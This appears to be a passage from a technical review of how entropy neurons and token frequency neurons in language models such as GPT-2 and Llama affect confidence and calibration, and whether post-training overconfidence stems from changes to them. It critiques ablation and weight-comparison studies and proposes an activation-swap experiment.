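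Suppose three tokens have frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10% in text, and the model exaggerates these to probabilities of 78%, 20% and 2%. Subtracting the frequency direction once (an α of −1) divides each probability by the token's frequency. After rescaling, the probabilities match the frequencies. The entropy rises from 0.59 to 0.90 nats, so the model has become less confident even though the change favored rare tokens.

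The same push can also make a model more confident. Suppose the model gives 80% to the rarest of the three tokens, 15% to the most common and 5% to the other. Dividing by the frequencies raises the rarest token from 80% to 95%. This may explain why neuron 417 in Pythia 410M made the model more confident on repeated text, the opposite of its effect on the correct predictions described above. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model sequences of 100 tokens twice in a row. On the second pass, where the model could predict the next token by copying and the right token was often uncommon, the neuron's activation went up, and holding it at its usual level raised the entropy. The effect of a token frequency neuron therefore depends on whether the most likely token is common or rare, while an entropy neuron that enlarges the divisor makes the output less certain in both cases.

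GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B also have token frequency neurons, and about 60% of these neurons' effect acts through the frequency direction. GPT-2's training text isn't public, so its token frequencies were estimated from 500 million tokens of a similar collection of web pages. In both models, the share is clearly negative for some other neurons, meaning that their effect along the frequency direction partly cancels their effect on the remaining logits. In Pythia 1B, token frequency neurons moved the output relative to the token frequency distribution about as much as entropy neurons did, but in GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons moved it considerably more.

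## How much of a model's calibration do these neurons explain?

A neuron can change a model's confidence without improving its calibration. To establish that confidence-regulating neurons explain calibration, researchers would need to show three things. First, removing the neurons should make calibration worse. Second, the neurons' activity should track the chance of error, so that they lower confidence most where the rest of the network is overconfident. A neuron that lowered confidence equally everywhere would add nothing, because training could get the same result by shrinking the unembedding weights. Third, other components shouldn't have the same effect, or the neurons would explain only part of the model's calibration.

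### What happens when researchers remove the neurons

Stolfo and colleagues tested neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, one of the strongest of the six entropy neurons they had found there. They "clipped" it by resetting its activation to the average whenever it rose above the average, and measured how this changed the loss on each token of web text. Clipping slightly lowered the loss on tokens that the model had predicted correctly, and raised it on tokens where the model had confidently predicted something else. In one text, GPT-2 Small reads the token "Mes" and confidently predicts "otherapy", which is wrong, but the neuron is active and keeps the loss from being even higher. Neuron 3228 in the last layer of Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern. Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging, because the neuron slightly raises the loss on correct predictions and prevents very large losses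 on wrong ones.

Any increase in temperature would produce this pattern, though. Dividing the logits by 1.25 produced it in the three-token example in the previous section, without using any information about the right answer. So these results show that the two neurons lower confidence, but not that they do so at the right moments.

The average loss over many tokens is more informative. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average keeps the neuron's constant contribution, so a rise in the average loss must come from losing its variation between tokens. Baroni and colleagues did this to the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium at once. Entropy fell by over 3% (about 0.09 nats), while the average loss changed by only 0.1% (roughly 0.003 nats). They take this thirtyfold difference as evidence that the neurons control how spread out the distribution is and hardly affect which tokens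 the model prefers.

Part of the difference would appear with any small change of scale, however. If β multiplies all the logits $z$, and $y$ is the right token, the loss and its rate of change are

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \ln\sum_j e^{\beta z_j} - \beta z_y, \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\beta} = \sum_j p_j z_j - z_y$$

while the entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$$

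As the logit scale β changes, the loss on a token changes at a rate equal to the difference between the average logit, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, and the right token's logit. In a calibrated model these differences cancel out over many tokens, so a small change in β barely affects the average loss. The entropy, however, falls whenever β rises, unless all the logits are equal.

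If a model has logits of 4, 2 and 0, and its probabilities (87%, 12% and 2%) exactly match how often each token is right, multiplying the logits by 1.05 lowers the entropy by 7% but raises the average loss by only 0.2%. The small change in GPT-2 Medium's loss therefore suggests that the model is close to its best temperature whether or not these three neurons respond to the context. Their responses improve its predictions only slightly, as measured by the loss that pre-training minimizes. Both teams measured entropy and loss after their ablations, but not ECE, so the effect on calibration is an inference.

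### When the neurons become active

Researchers can make a model very confident by repeating text. Stolfo and colleagues duplicated 100 tokens of web text to make a 200-token sequence. In the second half, GPT-2 Small can predict each token by looking up what came next the first time, and its loss and entropy drop considerably. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially, and entropy neurons changed more than any other neurons in the last layer.

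The researchers then clipped each neuron's activation during the second pass to its average from the first. Clipping neuron 2378 lowered the entropy by up to 70%, so without this neuron the model would copy with far more confidence. Clipping neuron 584 or 2123 slightly raised the entropy, so these two neurons make the model slightly more confident on repeated text.

Few real texts repeat 100 tokens exactly, so Stolfo and colleagues also collected 1,000 web texts in which a string of six tokens occurs twice. Neuron 2378 again had the largest effect, but the entropy fell by at most 20%. Another entropy neuron, 2870, was strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repetition. Caution makes sense there because even if "Mr. Smith" appears early in a text, a later "Mr." might introduce somebody else.

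The neurons respond to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues picked the three heads that do this most clearly: heads 1 and 5 in layer 5, and head 9 in layer 6. They switched a head off by forcing it to attend to the first token of the text, where inactive heads usually attend. Switching off head 1 in layer 5 cut neuron 2378's average activation on repeated text from about 9 to about 4. Switching off either of the other two heads alone made little difference, but switching off all three brought the activation close to its level when the text first appeared. Switching off heads in the same layers that don't perform induction had little effect.

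In a further experiment, the researchers replaced an induction head's output with its average output over repeated text. This removes the information about which token the head is copying but keeps whatever is common to all copying. When they did this to head 1 in layer 5, neuron 2378's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to a general signal that copying is under way. For five of the six neurons, this signal doesn't come straight from the induction heads. Later components, including an attention head in the last layer and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10, appear to pass it on. Inserting the average output during the first pass did little to activate the neurons, so the signal is probably not enough without other components.

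These experiments identify a cause of the neurons' activity, but they don't fit a simple account of the neurons as error detectors. Neuron 2378 is more active on the second pass, where GPT-2 Small is more accurate than on the first. The neuron responds to a situation in which the model becomes very confident, and lowering confidence there helps only if it is excessive. In exactly duplicated text, copying is always right, so lowering confidence helps only where the model fails to copy. In ordinary text, a repeated phrase often continues differently the second time, so lowering confidence can help more. A direct test would compare the neuron's activity with the gap between confidence and accuracy, but Stolfo and colleagues did not do this.

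Other neurons in the last layer raise confidence on repeated text, including neuron 417 in Pythia 410M, a token frequency neuron. When Stolfo and colleagues clipped it, the loss rose somewhat on tokens the model had predicted well and fell by more on tokens it had predicted badly, the reverse of the pattern for neuron 2378. The model's final confidence therefore depends on neurons with opposing effects, and ablating any one of them shows only that neuron's contribution.

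### Calibration without working entropy neurons

Entropy neurons have no effect in the versions of GPT-2 in which Baroni and colleagues fixed the normalization's divisor, so these models allow a broader test. If entropy neurons were responsible for most of a model's calibration, these models should be badly calibrated.

| | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, original model | 2.86 | 2.40 |
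| Entropy, fixed divisors | 2.53 | 2.38 |
| ECE, original model | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| ECE, fixed divisors | 0.034 | 0.025 |

(Baroni and colleagues print the original ECE of GPT-2 Medium as 0.0019, but their confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 shows that this is a slip.)

GPT-2 Medium did become noticeably overconfident. The loss of its entropy neurons probably explains some of this, but ablating the three neurons in the original model lowered the entropy by only about 0.09 nats, while fixing the divisors lowered it by 0.33. The comparison is rough because the model with fixed divisors also had some extra training, and other entropy neurons may contribute too.

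Baroni and colleagues concluded from a closer comparison in GPT-2 Small that the overconfidence has further causes. They ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in a control model that had received the same amount of extra training but kept its LayerNorms. The ablated model's entropy then matched that of the model with fixed divisors, at about 2.785 nats. If the missing neurons were the whole explanation, the two models should also have had the same loss, but their losses still differed by about 0.06 nats, or 2%. Before any ablation, the gap on a filtered version of the Pile was also about 0.06 nats, so disabling the neurons seems to have closed little or none of it.

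Baroni and colleagues suggest that the damage extends through the whole network. Every attention layer and MLP also lost its normalization, so their inputs varied more in size, which may have made these layers worse at representing uncertainty.

The arithmetic of normalization is probably another cause. Normalization gives a vector a fixed length (before the learned scale and shift), which limits how large the logits can get, while a fixed divisor sets no such limit. On three out of 10,000 texts from the Pile, GPT-2 XL with fixed divisors had losses of thousands to millions of nats on some tokens. These three texts raised its mean loss to 130, although the median was about 1. The high losses began where tabs, line breaks and other characters appeared in combinations that the extra training hadn't included.

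On ordinary text, however, GPT-2 XL stayed almost as well calibrated as before, even though its entropy neurons no longer had any effect. Its ECE rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. In the original GPT-2 XL, the neurons also behaved differently from those in the smaller models. Baroni and colleagues write that ablating the top three caused confidence "to increase rather than decrease". They probably mean that entropy increased, because they present GPT-2 XL as the exception and ablation had also raised confidence in GPT-2 Medium.

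GPT-2 XL is the clearest evidence that a model can be calibrated on next tokens without this mechanism. The neurons may still have contributed to calibration in the original model, because other components could have learned to replace them during the extra training.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) presents a partly heuristic theory, based on the training objective, that would account for such a takeover. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to a class of answers that are right 70% of the time. Its average log loss on whether they are right is 0.76 nats, and lowering its confidence to 70% would reduce this to 0.61. If the network can easily make that adjustment, training that minimizes log loss should already have made it. The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated on familiar kinds of question, provided it can tell from the question alone how its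 answers will be distributed.

According to this argument, training would improve calibration through whichever components can improve it, and entropy neurons may be one of several. Good calibration is therefore not evidence that a model relies on entropy neurons.

### Corrections before the last layer

Entropy neurons are in the last layer, so any correction of confidence in earlier layers must have another source. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) looked for such a correction in Phi-2, using MMLU, a broad benchmark of four-option exam-style questions. After each layer, they applied the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream, as if the network ended there. They used this technique, called the logit lens, to measure the accuracy and ECE of each layer's predictions.

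In Phi-2, whose layers run from 0 to 31, accuracy stays near the chance level of 25% until about layer 22, then climbs and levels off by layer 26. The ECE rises after layer 25, peaks around layer 28 and falls towards the end, while accuracy barely changes. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any one bin, follows the same pattern. Llama-3-8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B show similar trends. Joshi and colleagues call the last stretch a "confidence correction phase". It is clearest on knowledge tests. On reasoning tasks, accuracy keeps rising through the layers, which makes a separate correction of confidence harder to see.

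On this account, the entropy neurons in layer 31 could cause only the last step of the decline, and layers 29 and 30 would have to cause the rest. But the logit lens decodes every layer with a matrix trained for the last one, so some of the overconfidence around layer 28 may come from the method. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* applied the Tuned Lens, a variant that learns a separate translation for each layer, to five models and 12 datasets. The probability of the final prediction changed across the layers in largely the same way whether the model ended up certain or uncertain. The two results are compatible if the late layers reduce confidence by a similar amount on every question, but harder to reconcile if they reduce it mainly on the doubtful ones.

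Joshi and colleagues also tested the effective null space by deleting the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of the unembedding matrix's singular values. Accuracy hardly changed, and the calibration measures moved slightly in both directions. They conclude that the null space plays a limited, supporting role in calibration.

This test can't tell us much about entropy neurons. With the shortened matrix $\hat W_U$, the logits are

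$$\hat W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)$$

and the deletion leaves $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ exactly as it was. Entropy neurons can therefore still act through the divisor. The deletion only removes directions that already had little effect on the logits. If entropy neurons work as Stolfo and colleagues describe, deleting those directions should change very little, and that is roughly what happened.

Finally, Joshi and colleagues searched for a direction in the residual stream that carries the correction. With $A_i$ for the residual stream after layer $i$, they averaged the changes made by the last three layers, each scaled to a length of 1:

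$$\hat c = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31}\frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\lVert A_i - A_{i-1}\rVert}$$

Adding a small multiple of this vector to Phi-2's residual stream lowered both the ECE and the maximum calibration error without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from the humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It did not work in Mistral or Llama 2. The direction isn't concentrated in the null space, so the researchers attribute its effect to a different mechanism from that of entropy neurons.

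The experiment shows that Phi-2's confidence on multiple-choice questions is easy to correct. It is less clear whether it reveals how the model itself corrects its confidence. The vector is the same for every question, and adding it may just lower average confidence, which a single temperature could also do. Almost any added vector would also change the divisor in the final normalization. Comparing the vector with random ones of the same length would help separate these possibilities.

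### Evidence from factual questions

Stolfo and colleagues studied only next-token prediction and left question answering to future work. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents supplied in the prompt. They used six open models of 4 to 13 billion parameters. In three of them, they ablated the 30 last-layer neurons with the lowest LogitVar while the model answered conversational questions about short passages. Entropy fell consistently, whereas ablating 50 random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect. So neurons of this kind also lower confidence during question answering.

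Less encouragingly, the entropy neurons respond to copying, as they did with GPT-2's repeated text, including when the copied answer is right. Kuleshova and colleagues took correct answers on which the induction heads were especially active and ablated the five strongest of these heads. The loss and the entropy both rose, so the heads support the correct answer and make the model more confident in it. But the entropy neurons also became less active in all three models. This means that when a model correctly copies an answer from a document, its induction heads raise its confidence directly and lower it indirectly through the entropy neurons.

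Kuleshova and colleagues argue that this makes entropy a worse warning sign of hallucination. They scored each answer by the highest entropy at any of its tokens, then multiplied that score by a measure of how idle the induction heads were. For Llama 2 7B, this raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.72 on questions answered from web passages, but left it at 0.60 on news summaries. The improvement doesn't show that entropy neurons caused the problem, because the idleness measure may just add useful information. By itself, that measure had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73 in four other comparisons of hallucinated and grounded answers.

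Tighidet and colleagues come closer to testing factual knowledge by using prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. Ablating the entropy neurons shifted some answers towards the prompt, including answers that had come from training and answers that had matched neither source. The reported transition scores for this shift are 3.3% for GPT-2, 2% for Pythia-1.4B, 2.5% for Phi-1.5 and 6.2% for Llama-3-8B. These scores measure changes in which answer a model gives, so they are only indirect evidence about whether its confidence is justified.

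Good calibration on each next token doesn't guarantee good calibration over a whole passage. Cao and colleagues studied base models of up to 72 billion parameters and compared the entropy of the text they generate with their loss on human text. In an accurate model the two should start out close, but the entropy per token rises as the model writes more, because small errors in its output become part of its input. Larger models did little better on prose. At the typical rate of improvement on prose, cutting the error tenfold would take about 10 billion times as much data. This drift limits what a neuron that adjusts one token at a time could achieve, but it doesn't explain confident hallucinations, because it leaves the model with too little confidence.

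The ablations support a real but small contribution from these neurons to the calibration of next-token predictions in GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 XL, other components can replace that contribution. On factual questions, ablating the neurons changes the entropy and occasionally the answer. Measuring ECE and AUROC on the same questions with and without the neurons would show whether they also bring confidence closer to accuracy.

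## Does post-training change calibration by altering these neurons?

Most of the experiments so far used base models, but the models people talk to have also gone through post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers under the same log loss as in pre-training. Preference training then raises the probability of answers that human or automated judges preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to score answers as the judges would, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the language model learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, also undergo reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards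 (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each final answer is right.

There is plenty of evidence that post-trained models tend to be overconfident. Entropy neurons mostly lower confidence, so a natural guess is that post-training weakens them. The only evidence on this is one comparison of weights, which found almost no change.

### How post-training affects confidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) drew wide attention to the effect by showing that GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still says that instruction tuning and RLHF generally hurt calibration, even when they improve accuracy.

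Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, measured the effect in newer models. They took the probability of the chosen option's letter as the model's confidence and averaged the ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU. The average was 0.24 for Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, 0.16 for Qwen3-8B and 0.13 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Larger models in a family were usually better calibrated, but on math questions Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

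Luo and colleagues also measured calibration after each stage of post-training, using the Llama-3.1-8B checkpoints that the Allen Institute for AI released for its Tulu 3 recipe. On MedMCQA, the ECE was 0.15 after SFT, 0.25 after DPO, and 0.25 after RLVR. Most of the increase after SFT therefore came from DPO, the preference-training stage.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found a similar jump in answer-level confidence. It sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Base Mistral-7B and a version with SFT were fairly well calibrated, but a version with both SFT and DPO was much worse. The paper proposes that this happens because log loss rewards accurate probabilities, while the objectives in preference training and reinforcement learning don't.

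Suppose a model's information supports three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Log loss is lowest, on average, when the model outputs exactly those probabilities. If the model is instead rewarded with one point for each right answer, sampling answers in those proportions earns 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 points on average, while always giving the first answer earns 0.60. The reward therefore favors assigning 100% probability to the first answer, even though the model's information has not changed.

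In practice, RLHF also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the SFT version. With reward r(y) for answer y and a penalty of strength λ, the best possible distribution is

$$\pi^{*}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}$$

If the reward happened to be proportional to the log-probability that the reference model already gave each answer, so that r = c ln π_ref, this would become

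$$\pi^{*}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + c/\lambda}$$

For one-token answers, this is the same as multiplying all the logits by 1 + c/λ. If c equals λ, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. Real rewards don't follow this rule exactly, but preference training will act like a lower temperature to the extent that judges prefer answers to which the model already gave high probability.

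SFT uses log loss, yet the SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B already had an ECE of 0.15 on medical questions, compared with 0.09 on the same questions for Llama-3-8B, an older base model. This is consistent with the theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training data. The example conversations in SFT may have little in common with a medical exam.

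Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems can raise confidence further. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports on a Qwen3-8B model, with long reasoning turned off, trained with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On problems from a 2024 high-school math competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, even though many of its answers were wrong. The standard deviation of its confidence fell from about 0.08 to 0.03, which can make it harder to use confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

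The RLVR stage of Tulu 3, by contrast, barely changed the ECE on medical questions. This may be because verifiable rewards mostly cover subjects like math, so they sharpen answers there but have little effect on medical answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) nevertheless treats overconfidence as the normal result of RLVR. It argues that rewarding correctness doesn't produce calibration, which therefore needs its own training signal.

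Writing out intermediate steps also affects calibration, regardless of how the model was trained. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, base models that reasoned step by step on grade-school math were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 sampled answers differed from it. Post-trained models that reasoned this way were also underconfident on those problems, but overconfident on harder, competition-level ones. Comparing a reasoning model with a base model that answers immediately therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of the reasoning text.

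Lower entropy alone doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first token of a response fell steadily during RLHF. But a response can begin in many equally good ways, and settling on one of them doesn't make a model more confident in any fact.

Stated confidence has a separate route to inflation. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, whether or not the responses are good. A language model that trains on such scores learns to write "95%" more often. It can learn this without any change in the probabilities of the answers themselves, so entropy neurons are not an obvious cause. (Some researchers have traced inflated stated confidence to circuits elsewhere in the network.)

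*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a 2026 finding that instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user. So some of the measured gap between base and post-trained models may also come from prompting base models with plain text and post-trained models in a chat format.

### How much of the change a single temperature removes

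If post-training simply multiplied all the logits by a constant, dividing by the same constant would undo the damage. Luo and colleagues tried something close to this. They ran a base model and its post-trained version on the same unlabeled questions, divided the post-trained model's logits z by a temperature τ, and chose the τ that brought its probabilities closest to those of the base model:

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\min_{\tau > 0} \sum_{x \in A} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\mathrm{base}}(x)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\mathrm{post}}(x)/\tau)\bigr)$$

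Here A contains only the questions on which both models choose the same option. When the models disagree, the base model's confidence is a poor guide to how confident the post-trained model should be. Suppose the base model chose a wrong option and gave the right one 10%, and the post-trained model gives the right one 90%. To match the base model, τ would have to cut the 90% drastically, although the new answer is right. The best match may even be an infinite temperature, which gives each of four options 25%. When Luo and colleagues included such questions, the corrected models were underconfident.

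The method worked well on the questions where the models agreed. The table gives the results for the Tulu 3 versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA.

| Training so far | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

The Brier scores are especially informative because a model can't get a good one just by assigning every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy. DPO raised the score by 0.045 (higher is worse), but scaling the logits by a single temperature removed the entire increase and left the three versions practically equal. On these questions, the extra overconfidence from DPO therefore behaves like a rescaling of the logits.

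On MMLU, Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each subject. This reduced the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 0.24 to 0.09, slightly better than the 0.10 that ordinary temperature scaling achieved with labeled answers. (The labeled sets were small.)

An entropy neuron also rescales the logits, so these results are compatible with post-training acting through such neurons. But they are only weak evidence for it, because temperature scaling, which became popular as a fix for overconfident image classifiers, works on many networks regardless of why they are overconfident.

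The GPT-4o results are another reason for caution. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's base model, so Luo and colleagues used base models from three other families. With each of them, GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 0.21 to between 0.07 and 0.08. These models couldn't contain information about what post-training changed inside GPT-4o. They probably helped because their confidence reflects how hard the questions are. A temperature that corrects overconfidence therefore shows that the overconfidence is fairly uniform across questions, but doesn't identify its cause.

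Rescaling also can't be the whole change, because it doesn't change which option ranks first, and post-trained models choose different options from their base models on some questions.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared base Llama 2 with its RLHF-trained chat version on paraphrases of the same questions. Differences between paraphrases accounted for a larger share of the total variation in the chat model's answers, which the paper interprets as a possible sign of overfitting during post-training. This result doesn't rule out pure rescaling, which can have the same effect. Suppose a model gives an answer 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. The wording accounts for only 4% of the variance in sampled answers, and chance for the rest. If the log-odds become four times as large, the probabilities become 84% and 16%, and the wording accounts for 45% of the variance, because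 rescaling has amplified the model's existing sensitivity to wording.

### Whether the neurons change

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these neurons directly in base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B. In each model's last layer, they took the 25% of neurons with the longest output weight vectors and chose the ten with the lowest LogitVar, which measures how unevenly a neuron changes the logits. They then counted how many of the base model's ten neurons were also among the post-trained model's ten.

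| Base model | Post-trained version | Neurons in both sets of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT only | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full post-training | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT only | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | Full post-training | 9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Full post-training | 9 |

Chance can't explain this much overlap. The last layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so two random sets of ten from the top quarter would share 0.03 neurons on average. The shared neurons also had similar weights before and after post-training. Du and colleagues divided the length of each neuron's output weights by the logarithm of its LogitVar and compared the sizes of these ratios. The average size was 0.088, and the average difference was less than 1% of that in four of the five pairs and about 2% in Llama 2.

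Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models. Their data rule out one version of the hypothesis, in which post-training replaces the entropy neurons or redirects their output. The broader conclusion doesn't follow, because output weights determine only a neuron's effect per unit of activation. How active the neuron is depends on its input weights and on what it receives from earlier layers. Du and colleagues didn't compare the neurons' input weights or activations, and they didn't ablate the neurons. They also relied on earlier work for the claim that confidence changes, without measuring calibration in their own models.

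For example, suppose that without a particular entropy neuron, three tokens would have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and the part of the residual stream that affects the logits has a length of 10. The neuron's output weights have a length of 1.5 and lie entirely in the effective null space. In the base model its activation is 9, so it adds a vector of length 13.5. This increases the residual stream's total length to √(100 + 182.25) = 16.8, so the normalization divides the logits by 1.68, and the most likely token gets a probability of 72%.

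Now suppose that post-training changes some earlier layers, so that the neuron's activation on the same prompt is only 4. The neuron then adds a vector of length 6, which makes the total length √(100 + 36) = 11.7 and shrinks the logits by a factor of 1.17. The most likely token gets 82%. If the model is right 72% of the time in such cases, it has gone from perfectly calibrated to overconfident by about 10 percentage points. The output weights are identical in both models, so Du and colleagues' comparison would show complete overlap and no difference in any weight statistic.

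A fall from 9 to 4 is plausible, because roughly this happened to neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small on repeated text when Stolfo and colleagues switched off one attention head six layers earlier. They did not change any weights in the last layer.

In the control model that Baroni and colleagues made by giving GPT-2 Medium 500 steps of ordinary extra training, the three strongest entropy neurons were the same as in the original, but ablating them had much less effect. This was not post-training in the usual sense, and Baroni and colleagues suspect that their training settings caused the decline. Still, a comparison like Du and colleagues' would have shown complete overlap here without revealing that the neurons had become less important.

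The high overlap may also not be specific to entropy neurons. Post-training generally makes small changes to a model's weights, so almost any set of neurons selected by weight would probably look similar afterwards. Comparing the overlap with that of other kinds of neuron would have tested this. Small changes to weights can still have large effects on behavior. In the same paper, base Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests and the fully post-trained version refused 98%. Du and colleagues compared refusal directions in the models' activations and used them for steering, and found that post-training had changed the refusal direction. They didn't run a similar test for confidence.

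Du and colleagues' selection rule may also have missed some relevant neurons. It keeps only the 25% of neurons with the largest output weights, but Tighidet and colleagues found that the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B have unusually small ones. If this is also true of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, the rule could have removed many entropy neurons before the search began. Du and colleagues also didn't look for token frequency neurons, which could matter here because chat responses use words in different proportions from web text.

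Finally, Du and colleagues didn't examine the Tulu 3 DPO version of Llama-3.1-8B, which would be more useful for explaining the effect. They examined the SFT version that precedes it, and its ten neurons all matched the base model's. In Luo and colleagues' test, the ECE was 0.15 for the SFT version and rose to 0.25 after DPO.

### Other ways to make the output sharper

A weaker input to the entropy neurons is only one of several changes that would make a post-trained model more confident. The part of the residual stream that the unembedding matrix reads could also become longer. If it has length r and the part in the null space has length n, normalization scales the logits in proportion to

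$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + n^2}}$$

This rises when n falls or when r grows. Alternatively, post-training could raise the favored token's logit directly, for instance through other neurons in the last layer or changes to the unembedding matrix. The table continues the example above, with each change sized so that the top token gets the same probability.

| | Readable length r | Entropy neuron's activation | Probabilities |
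|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 9 | 72%, 22%, 7% |
| Weaker input to the neuron | 10 | 4 | 82%, 15%, 3% |
| Longer readable part | 22.5 | 9 | 82%, 15%, 3% |
| Top logit raised by 0.63 | 10 | 9 | 82%, 13%, 4% |

The second and third rows have the same probabilities, so the model's output alone can't show which of these two explanations is right. Both are rescalings, and a temperature would correct them equally well. The last row differs slightly because raising one logit leaves the odds between the other two tokens at 3.3 to 1, as in the base model, while rescaling increases them to 5.6 to 1. Comparing the odds between lower-ranked options before and after post-training would therefore help distinguish a direct change to the top logit from a rescaling.

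The formula also limits how much the neurons can explain. When n is zero, the scale factor is at its maximum, and the top token in the example has a probability of 87%. If a post-trained model gave that token 98%, silencing the entropy neurons completely would not fully explain the increase, and the readable part must also have changed. In a real model, researchers could calculate this limit for each question from the base model's residual stream.

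Some evidence suggests that post-training changes the computation well before the last layer. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the entropy of predictions at each layer in math models before and after reinforcement learning. In base Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the entropy fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10. After reinforcement learning, it stayed above 5 nats until somewhere between layers 15 and 20. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed the same pattern. The last-layer neurons in these models therefore probably receive different inputs after post-training, but the measurements don't show whether the entropy neurons become less active. The same changes could just as well increase the norm of the part of the residual stream that affects the logits.

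### Swapping activations between models

A transplant experiment would test the neurons' role directly. Researchers would give two versions of a model the same question, record how active each entropy neuron is in the better calibrated version, and impose those activations on the overconfident one. If S is the set of neurons, and $n_i^{\mathrm{cal}}$ and $n_i^{\mathrm{over}}$ are the activations of neuron i in the two versions, the residual stream of the overconfident model becomes

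$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in S}\bigl(n_i^{\mathrm{cal}} - n_i^{\mathrm{over}}\bigr)\,w_{\mathrm{out}}^{(i)}$$

The model then applies its own final normalization and unembedding matrix. Du and colleagues found that the neurons' output weights barely change in post-training, so an activation of 9 adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream in both models.

Du and colleagues moved activations between models in a similar way in another part of their study. They asked models whether simple statements were true, and copied internal states between the base and post-trained models in both directions. Copying from the base model to the post-trained one almost always worked, but copying the other way often failed. Post-training seems to keep the old representations usable and add new ones that the base model can't use. Transplanting single-neuron activations should be less fragile than transplanting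 whole internal states, because it changes only how strongly the model adds vectors that both versions already use.

The SFT and DPO versions of Tulu 3 would be a good pair, because their ECEs on MedMCQA are 0.149 and 0.251 and only one stage of training separates them. The base model would be a useful third. All of them should get identical prompts, to rule out effects of the chat format. The share of the gap that the neurons explain would be

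$$\frac{\mathrm{ECE}_{\mathrm{over}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\mathrm{swap}}}{\mathrm{ECE}_{\mathrm{over}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\mathrm{cal}}}$$

If the swap lowered the ECE of the DPO version from 0.251 to 0.241, the neurons would account for about a tenth of the difference. If it lowered the ECE to 0.161, they would account for nearly nine tenths, which would refute Du and colleagues' conclusion for this model.

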